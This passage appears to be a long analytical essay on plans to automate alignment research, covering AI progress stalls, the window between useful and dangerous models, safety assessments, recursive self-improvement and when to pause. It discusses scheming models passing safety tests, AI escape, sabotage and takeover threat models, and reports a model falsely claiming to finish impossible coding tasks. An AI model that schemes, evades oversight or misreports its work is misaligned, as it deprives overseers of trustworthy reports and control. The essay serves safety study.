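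Researchers would also need trusted models for experiments. To test a method for detecting misalignment, for example, they can train a flaw into one copy of a model and see whether the method distinguishes that copy from an unaltered one. The test is worthless if the unaltered copy was already misaligned. Greenblatt predicts that the best trusted models will be much more capable than those of 2025, but he thinks it plausible that they won't be.

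Another reason to keep using weaker models is that they need less computing power, which may be scarcer than labour once AI does most of the research. In Greenblatt's example, an experiment requires a model to process a million inputs, while the AI researcher that sets it up processes only 1,000. If the AI researcher spends ten times as much effort and finds a way to run the experiment on a model that uses a hundredth of the computing power, the total falls from about 1,001,000 units to 20,000, a factor of 50. Greenblatt acknowledges that the experiment on the weaker model would not be a perfect substitute. But if he is broadly right, test set-ups that people build for today's models during a stall could still be in use long after it ends.

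### Whether a stall really gives people more time

A stall gives people more time, but nobody will know in advance how long it will last. Researchers who expect a ten-year stall might start a long theoretical project and find that they have only three years. A stall among the leading developers also gives others time to catch up, so more companies could be competing when progress resumes.

The cause of the stall affects how it ends. If existing methods stop producing better models, companies will still have their data centres and may go on building more. When somebody finds a better method, they can use it on all that hardware at once. For instance, if computing power doubled every year during a five-year stall, the new method would start with 32 times as much as there was when the stall began. Models might then improve so quickly that people would have less time to use them for alignment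 research than without the stall.

A shortage of chips or electricity would leave less spare hardware, so progress would probably resume gradually as companies built more. However, the shortage would also give them a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, which they could use immediately on their existing machines.

A new method could also make some earlier alignment work obsolete. Interpretability tools designed for today's language models might not work on a system with a different structure. Research on general questions, such as what counts as good evidence that a system is safe, is more likely to remain useful.

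Alignment research could lose money and attention if AI progress stalls. Funders cut back sharply on AI research after disappointments in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Much more money is now at stake. Constantin (2026) notes in the *Stanford AI100 report* that the chipmaker Nvidia accounted for over 15% of the gains in US shares in 2025. If investors lost confidence, companies might cut safety research before work that brings in revenue, especially if their models no longer seemed to be getting more dangerous.

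Some evidence suggests that attention to safety rises with AI capability. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, while the company's AI tools became more capable. OpenAI attributed the rise to recruitment and to existing employees moving towards safety work. Those employees could move back if the danger seemed to recede. But a lull could also free skilled machine learning researchers and computing power for alignment, if someone were willing to pay for them.

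Leike's view that slow progress leaves more time is therefore most convincing if the stall is long, it ends gradually, and the field does not lose money and people during it. A stall does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### Whether progress is slowing in late 2026

The main measures show no general stall in late 2026. The best known is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. More recently it has doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold a year.

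*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

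These tasks resemble conceptual alignment research, so the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to automate it. They show that models are weak at this work, but not that models have stopped improving at it.

#### Problems with the measurements

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much harder a task it could manage. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. A modest slowdown would have been just as hard to detect.

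In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that people can learn little about reliability from a 50% success rate, and that METR's graph covers only software tasks. Both points are fair, but they are more about how capable the models are than whether they are still improving. As he notes, the graph for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level.

Benchmarks can also make it look as if progress has stopped when it hasn't. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores have little room to rise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Solaiman et al., 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated in this way, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

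#### The capability index and Anthropic's internal models

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks, so the saturation of any one matters less. Naam, who doubts that AI is about to improve itself very rapidly, says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that scores on the index have risen steadily for years.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, and progress on that version has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

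The estimate includes three models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. A company can keep its best models private, so even a long gap between public releases would not prove that progress had stalled.

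METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the figure from the public report, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress is more likely to slow when companies can no longer increase their spending so fast.

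#### Results from everyday research

Models do much worse on real research tasks than on benchmarks. Naam calculates from the companies' data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts predicted.

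AI progress can be slower than forecast without stalling. According to TechRadar, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. But the figures suggest that models were becoming more useful to researchers during the months when Naam saw slow growth.

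New models do not always improve in every respect. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one reviewer's experience with one model, so it is weak evidence about the overall trend.

#### Reasons to expect a slowdown

People who expect a slowdown rely mainly on arguments about the limits of current methods. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing power. A company that devotes 1% of this spending to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by spending 9% more overall, but if the share is half, the same increase requires 5.5 times as much total spending. The philosopher Toby Ord has made a related argument that reinforcement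 learning needs very large increases in computing power to produce modest gains.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not teach them enough about the physical world or how to plan. If he is right, progress on coding and mathematics could continue for some time, then stall until somebody develops a different kind of system. Constantin reports that Stanford's AI100 study also describes scaling (improving models by making them larger and training them for longer) as hitting limits.

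Others expect a shortage of chips or electricity to slow companies down. METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against this, since METR is confident that the recent speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But researchers also need computing power to test new ideas. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, a shortage could slow progress even when the AI is good enough to continue.

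## What happens if superintelligence arrives sooner than planned

If superintelligence arrives early, a plan to automate alignment research can lose time in two ways. Models might become both useful and dangerous sooner than expected, which leaves people less time to prepare. Or models might become useful on schedule but dangerous soon afterwards, which leaves people less time to work with capable AI. The second case is much worse for a plan that relies on AI labour, because it shortens the window between models becoming useful for alignment research and AI becoming able to disempower humanity.

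### The two feedback loops

The length of the window depends partly on what people use capable AI for. In Carlsmith's capability loop, they use it to help build more capable AI, and in his safety loop, they use AI they can already handle safely to help prepare for its successor.

He pictures each developer as having a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built, and a safety range, the most capable AI it could handle safely. People risk losing control when the frontier moves past the range. Suppose the range starts ten points ahead. If the frontier advances by five points a month and the range by four, the frontier catches up in ten months. If the range advances by six points a month instead, the frontier never catches up, even though AI is improving just as fast. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the range advances relative to the frontier.

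The safety loop can work by extending the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, or by holding back the frontier, for example by producing evidence of danger that persuades developers to wait. Holding back also limits the loop because, as Carlsmith notes, a developer that stops building more capable models also stops getting more capable help with safety.

The capability loop has a financial advantage over the safety loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. A better way to check whether a model is lying may bring in no revenue. Carlsmith worries that companies will not put enough resources into the safety loop even if it works.

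Some critics doubt that the safety loop can start. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who think relying on AI to solve alignment is an "ordering error", because people would have to align the AI before it could safely help. The 2026 experiments count against the strongest version of this view, since models that nobody had fully aligned still found better training methods for well-understood failures. The objection is harder to answer for work that people cannot check.

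### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why the time between useful models and dangerous ones matters so much. Suppose that aligning superintelligence takes 6,000 researcher-years, that 600 people are working on it, and that useful models make each of them ten times as productive. The plan expects useful models after three years and dangerous ones after four. The researchers would complete 1,800 researcher-years of work in the first three years and 6,000 in the fourth, for a total of 7,800.

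| Scenario | Models become useful | Models become dangerous | Researcher-years completed by then | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | Year 3 | Year 4 | 7,800 | 130% |
| Both a year earlier | Year 2 | Year 3 | 7,200 | 120% |
| All AI progress twice as fast | Year 1.5 | Year 2 | 3,900 | 65% |
| Window cut to three months | Year 3 | Year 3.25 | 3,300 | 55% |
| Stall | Never | Never | 6,000 after ten years | 100% |

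If the stall lasts ten years, researchers finish the work without AI help. If the dates when models become useful and when they become dangerous both come a year earlier, researchers lose one year of unaided work, or 600 researcher-years, and still finish. If models become dangerous only three months after they become useful, researchers lose nine months in which they would have worked at ten times the usual speed, or 4,500 researcher-years, and complete only 55% of the work needed.

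The work completed is *N* × (*U* + *sW*), where *N* is the number of researchers, *U* is the number of years before models become useful, *s* is the speed-up and *W* is the length of the window in years. With a tenfold speed-up, researchers complete as much work in one month of the window as in ten months before it. If models become useful after three years, the researchers need a window of about eight and a half months. If models were useful from the first day, a one-year window would be enough.

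Faster AI progress would probably bring forward both the date when models become useful and the date when they become dangerous, and shorten the window between them. If everything happened twice as fast, models would become dangerous after two years, earlier than in any other row of the table. But the window would last six months, so the researchers would get more done than if models became useful on schedule and dangerous three months later.

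How much AI speeds up the work matters as much as how long the window lasts. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if people spend no more than a tenth of the original time on checking and on whatever work AI cannot do. If checking takes a fifth of the original time, the speed-up is at most fivefold, and the researchers complete at most 4,800 researcher-years of work even if superintelligence arrives on schedule. To finish within a three-month window, they would need a 28-fold speed-up.

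### Work that takes a fixed amount of time

Counting researcher-years assumes that people can divide the work as they like. Suppose one essential task takes 18 months no matter how many researchers join in, and can't start until useful models exist. For example, researchers might need to follow such a model through several rounds of training to see whether its aims change. In the original plan, models become useful after three years and dangerous after four, so the task would finish after four and a half years, six months too late, even though the researchers had done more than enough work in total.

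If both dates came a year earlier, the window between them would still be one year, and the 18-month task would still finish six months late. With a three-month window, it would finish 15 months late. Extra computing power would not help, and faster AI would shorten only part of the task. If the task consisted of six months of thinking and 12 months of waiting for training runs, AI that thought ten times as fast would cut the total to about 12 and a half months, still slightly longer than a one-year window.

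Researchers could fit the task into the time available by doing six months of the work beforehand on weaker models, if those models were similar enough for the results to carry over. Otherwise they would need more time.

### Leike's reasons for expecting enough time

Leike told Filan that large training runs take months, which would give automated alignment researchers time to help before their successors arrived.

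In the worked example, a few months is not enough time to finish the work. If the next model takes three months to train, the researchers complete 55% of the work in that time. They may have less time if the company is already training the next model when it discovers that the current one is useful.

Companies can also shorten the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a six-month training run would take two months a year later on the same hardware. Companies have strong reasons to use the savings to train a better model, but a company in a race could choose the shorter run. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on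 experiments, which AI could help design and run more efficiently.

Leike's argument that equal automation helps alignment more, because it is the smaller field, fails if both fields speed up by the same factor. Suppose getting from useful models to dangerous ones would take ten years of capability research at the old pace. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast, the transition takes one year. If alignment research also becomes ten times as fast, 600 researchers do 6,000 researcher-years of work in that year, the same amount they would have done in ten years without AI.

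Leike's conclusion therefore needs another premise, such as that returns diminish faster in capability research than in alignment research. If ten times as much labour made capability research only three times as fast, the window would last three years and four months. Alignment researchers who got the full tenfold speed-up would complete 20,000 researcher-years of work in that time.

There is some reason to expect this, because capability research is already crowded and extra researchers achieve less if they have to wait for computing power. But nobody has measured the effect well. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in AI research.

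Automation could also speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capability researchers can usually measure whether an idea works, whereas alignment researchers have to spend more time judging results. If capability research became ten times as fast and alignment research only five times as fast, alignment researchers would complete 3,000 researcher-years in the window, half of what they would have completed without automation.

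Leike told Filan that AI could not keep improving itself "without also improving your alignment a lot". This is plausible for weaknesses that hold back both capabilities and alignment research, but less plausible for skill at judging whether a successor is safe.

### How automation changes the safety tax

The safety tax is the amount a developer has to spend to build a technology safely, and it changes as the technology becomes more powerful. Cotton-Barratt points out that for most technologies, progress has little effect on people's ability to pay the tax. Better solar panels, for example, do not help anyone do safety research or negotiate a treaty. AI could help with both, or it could speed up capability research first and raise the tax.

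Suppose a company employs ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, and this ratio is just enough to keep its models safe. AI then makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive. To restore the original balance, the company would need five times as many safety researchers. If it could not afford this, or if its competitors would not do the same, it would have to slow its capability research or accept more risk.

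Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks AI only about as smart as people would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe. It would have difficulty building an independent base of power, or secretly assembling enough computing power to become a leading AI developer. It might try to influence a company from the inside, but the company would have far more power and could look for signs of this.

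He expects the tax to fall again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. By then, researchers and their AI systems should have learned a lot about aligning powerful AI, and the dangers should be clear enough for people to agree on precautions. Stronger AI may also be better at the judgement that alignment requires.

One field of research could get far ahead of another once people no longer do most of the work but AI is not yet good at every kind of research. AI might then already be superhuman at capability research, which has good measures of success, but not at safety research. While people still do most of the work, automation advances slowly enough that no field gets very far ahead. Once AI is good at every kind of research, people can largely choose which fields it works on.

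Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture. One reader doubted that superintelligent AI would be good at philosophical questions unless its developers made a special effort, and put the chance at 30% or 40%. If the reader is right, safety research might never catch up by itself, and the tax might stay high.

Fast progress is especially harmful if the alignment tax peaks midway through AI development. AI would reach the most dangerous period sooner and pass through it faster, leaving people less time for the research that is supposed to lower the tax afterwards. AI might also help rival companies or governments agree to accept a high tax, but only if it becomes good at brokering such agreements before the peak.

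### Safety assessments that are confidently wrong

If people run out of time to align a superintelligence and know it, they might be able to persuade a company to wait. Bowkis and colleagues worry more that automated research will produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, even when the AIs doing the research are not scheming.

The final product of automated alignment research is called an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next model is not scheming. The estimate could be wrong because reviewers missed errors in some of the research. Even if every paper is sound, it could also be wrong if whoever combines the evidence overlooks what the papers have in common.

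For example, suppose people initially think a model is as likely to be scheming as not, then test it in ten studies. An aligned model would pass every study, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer.

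Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. Under these assumptions, a model that passes all ten has about a 9% chance of being a schemer, more than 90 times the earlier figure. Running another hundred studies based on the same theory would hardly change this, because if the theory is wrong, a scheming model would pass those too.

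Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs that do research to share more assumptions than human researchers do. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas unless the researchers gave them different starting points.

Connections between papers can be hard to find, because papers may depend on one another as a group even if no two of them seem connected. A new ability could also undermine many papers at once. For instance, if a model learned to influence how training changed it, every study that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable.

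Researchers could try to avoid the problem by having an AI system choose a few especially important papers for people to examine closely. But they would then have to trust the system's judgement about which papers were important, which is also hard to check.

### Why haste makes errors more likely

Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of AI research to put pressure on reviewers, and a short window adds to that pressure. In the worked example, the 600 researchers still have 4,200 researcher-years of work to do when models become useful. If they do nothing but check research, they can spend one day on every seven days' worth with a year available, or one day on every 28 with three months.

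Researchers would also have less chance to discover mistakes. They often find an error only when somebody builds on the result or tries to repeat it. A team with three months might have to decide whether a model is safe before anyone has done either.

Rapid progress could also weaken the plan to have each model help assess the next. Bowkis and colleagues say the hope is that each new model will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the older model can do the research needed to align it. If capabilities jump, the older model may not be able to do that research. Models also tend to behave worse when a task is too hard for them. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, when given an impossible coding task, falsely claimed in 29% of attempts to have finished it.

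### Ways to make automated research more trustworthy

Training AI on human approval will not solve the problem if people approve of work that is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives. One is to train AI on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on what it learns carrying over to the harder ones. For example, developers might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then design better ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the AI may only learn to predict the results of a bad test. Researchers would need a much better theory of how training carries over between tasks.

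The other approach is scalable oversight. Existing methods that break a hard question into easier ones rely on people being able to combine the answers in a simple way. In a safety assessment, the answers are uncertain and many depend on the same assumptions, so researchers would need new methods that account for this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and safety engineering, where people already use probability diagrams to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

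Another proposal is "compactification", in which an AI system condenses a large body of research into a few new studies. A second AI system reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed version is scored by how accurate the predictions are. Reviewers would then have much less to read. However, if the original studies all shared a mistaken assumption, the condensed version could repeat it and still score well.

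Red-teaming could show how many errors reviewers miss. One team would have an AI system hide flaws in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about the risk of complacency, similarly suggests giving safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them, to see whether they notice. If they missed simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find subtle ones. The writer has since decided that the experiment mostly would not work as proposed, but that a similar one might.

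Researchers can also test AI systems on finished projects that are too recent to appear in their training data. They could give a system the notes and code from partway through a project, then compare its next steps with what the human team did and found.

All these remedies need their own experiments. A team that waits for useful models before starting those experiments will have to develop its checking methods when it already needs to use them.

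### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI companies now publish some evidence of how far the capability loop has gone. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason to treat the figures cautiously.

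OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the measurements behind the company's claim to have an automated research intern. Until June, coding agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 a day.

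These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents more than how much the agents achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays do not mean agents could replace 3.1 researchers. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

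OpenAI found more direct signs that agents were helping with everyday problems. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical support. Attendance at several teams' help sessions had fallen, and one team had stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Staff also reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, which had been delaying work.

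The Decoder reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Models have also become better at reproducing published work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on this benchmark in 2024 and solved nearly all of it 15 months later.

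AI has sped up research less than the usage figures might suggest. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). That is broadly consistent with METR's later estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI assistance.

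OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further that same weekend, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Whether the capability loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee such an acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

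They estimate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. In recent years, the efficiency of training methods and the amount of research effort have both grown about threefold a year. This suggests that each time efficiency doubles, it takes about twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Doubling efficiency also raises models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is equivalent to about 15% more research productivity per point.

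In the paper's notation, the condition is:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term is about 1 and the third about 6.5, so the second has to be greater than about 0.15.

The actual gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

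Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be at most about 4% per point. But the calculation averages over two years, and the gain from each extra point has probably been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists one estimate that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. Using that figure in the same formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that AI companies have mostly not published.

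The acceleration could also stop after a short spurt. Suppose two steps in training use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Some improvements have limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. And some new training methods bring large gains only when companies use more computing power, so a shortage of chips could limit those gains.

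The loop might improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to speed up tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than to speed up everything at once. AI could then become very skilled at designing training methods or breaking into computers while remaining poor at conceptual alignment research. It could also discover a more efficient way of learning, which would improve its other abilities.

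In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better methods, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. Both groups made these estimates before the rapid increase in AI use at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

A single speedup can upset an alignment plan, even if it doesn't sustain itself. In the worked example, researchers complete only 65% of the work if AI progress doubles in speed at the start and never speeds up again. Anthropic's research had already sped up by close to that much in 2026, although progress across the industry may have sped up less.

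## When slowing AI development would help alignment research most

The 600 researchers in the earlier example become ten times as productive once they have useful models. A six-month slowdown before those models exist gives them time for 300 more researcher-years of work, while the same slowdown afterwards gives them time for the equivalent of 3,000. If companies and governments will accept only a limited delay, they seem to gain most by saving it until AI can do much of the research.

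Carlsmith argues that slowing down helps most in the "sweet spot", the window when AI can greatly help with safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. A pause before the window mostly gives people more time to work unaided, and after it people have to work with systems capable of taking over. Timing can decide whether the research gets finished. For example, if models become dangerous three months after they become useful, the researchers complete 55% of the work. A six-month pause before the window raises that to 60%, and a six-month pause inside it raises it to 105%. A pause inside the window also helps with tasks that cannot start without useful models. Adding six months to a one-year window would leave just enough time for an 18-month task of this kind, while a pause before the window would not help with it.

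### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the total amount of slowdown is fixed, so that slowing down for a month early on leaves one month less for later. This is plausible for a company that is six months ahead of its rivals, because it can give up that lead only once. It is less obvious for governments, whose willingness to restrain AI can grow or shrink.

It also assumes that people can recognise the sweet spot. Carlsmith mentions that they may not be able to, which is more likely because there are no good tests for conceptual skill or for the ability to disempower humanity. Overestimating how long the sweet spot lasts is also worse than underestimating it. A developer that stops three months too early loses three months of useful slowdown, while one that stops three months too late may lose control of its models.

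Finally, people must be able to stop on time. If governments need six months to agree on a pause and the window lasts three months, they have to start negotiating before models are useful. Carlsmith expects AI in the sweet spot to be able to drive rapid capability progress, which would make stopping especially tempting to put off. He considers this stage more frightening to spend time in than any earlier one, partly because safeguards may be all that prevents the AI from having a way to take over.

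### The case for slowing down earlier

Carlsmith himself doubts that the amount of slowdown is fixed. An early pause could give companies and governments practice at coordinating, lead them to build the systems a later pause would need, and make more policies seem realistic. He also thinks people are right to be suspicious of a plan to race towards disaster and brake at the last moment, because developers might not brake in time and the race might create too much momentum for anyone to stop. He finds no decisive argument for saving restraint until the sweet spot, but thinks the possibility is worth keeping in mind.

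Early slowdowns can also make later research more productive. Suppose useful models would speed up researchers' work fivefold, or tenfold if the researchers first spent six months preparing ways to check AI work. If they have three years before the models arrive and a one-year window to use them, a six-month pause spent on preparation before the window lets them complete 8,100 researcher-years of work. If they skip the preparation and pause for six months during the window instead, they complete 6,300. The advantage of saving the pause for the window therefore depends on whether researchers will be ready to use the models when they arrive.

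Some researchers hold the stronger view that AI labour will remain unsafe or unhelpful until people make radical progress on alignment without it. If they are right, pausing in the supposed sweet spot would achieve little, because the models' research would be untrustworthy or useless. It would be better to pause early, while models are weak, until people have done the research themselves, which takes ten years in the worked example. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would need a longer pause, because they want people to enhance their own intelligence first.

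The case for giving people more time early on is much stronger for conceptual research, where models still contribute little, than for work on failures that people already know how to measure. Carlsmith thinks anyone who relies only on restraint or human research has a heavy burden of proof. Long global pauses are hard to achieve, and giving up on AI labour now would mean abandoning what he calls the most powerful and most dangerous tool available before anyone has seriously tried it. The experiments of 2026 support his view for the measurable failures.

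### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence from the perspective of people alive today. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Waiting makes the surgery safer, but some patients die before they can have it.

In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching now therefore increases life expectancy whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true if the risk of superintelligence going badly is below about 97%.

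Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. In this version, life expectancy is highest if they launch when the risk has dropped to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *k*)

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If it removes half each year, they should hold out for about 3%.

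The model's optimal wait before launch is longest when progress is fairly slow, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is zero if there is no progress, 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year.

#### Safety progress before and after AGI

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a more detailed version, which assumes that safety research speeds up when artificial general intelligence (AGI) first becomes available. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier improvements.

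One of his scenarios has AGI arriving in five years. If the risk of a launch today would be 20%, his assumed rates reduce it as follows:

| Period | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 15.5% |
| Just after AGI | 3.6 months | 70% | 10.8% |
| Next period | 1 year | 25% | 8.1% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 6.3% |
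| Long run | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The first 3.6 months with AGI reduce the risk by more than the five years before it. In the model, the best time to launch in this scenario is 9.4 months after AGI arrives. The best delay is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. These calculations also give less weight to years far in the future and to each extra year of an already long life.

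If developers could also bring AGI forward, the model's optimal policy for an initial risk of 20% or 50% would be to skip the five years entirely, then pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how risky the system is but researchers can test it. People then need a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by about two years because good results allow an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. Tests that share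 a mistaken assumption would also make launches in his model riskier than they appear.

#### How far the model supports a late pause

Bostrom and Carlsmith both favour late pauses, but Bostrom's comes later. He would pause once an AGI is complete so that people can study it, though by then it may already be past the danger threshold. His model assumes that the risk of an AI catastrophe arises only at launch, so working with the system for months beforehand adds no risk. If an AGI could escape or sabotage research while people were studying it, the best time to pause would be earlier, closer to Carlsmith's sweet spot.

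The result depends largely on the assumed rates of progress. Researchers in the model also get the same burst of progress however little they have prepared. This makes skipping the earlier years look better than it would be if they needed that time to develop ways of checking AI work.

Bostrom warns that his results do not imply any particular policy, because real pauses can go wrong. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one, whereas Carlsmith hopes that practice with pausing would help. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military projects. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

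He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead now, so the pause would be short. If rivals are level, he suggests a temporary agreement to suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, the paper concludes that superintelligence is worth pursuing, and that a pause at the very end might make sense but would be risky.

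#### What critics say

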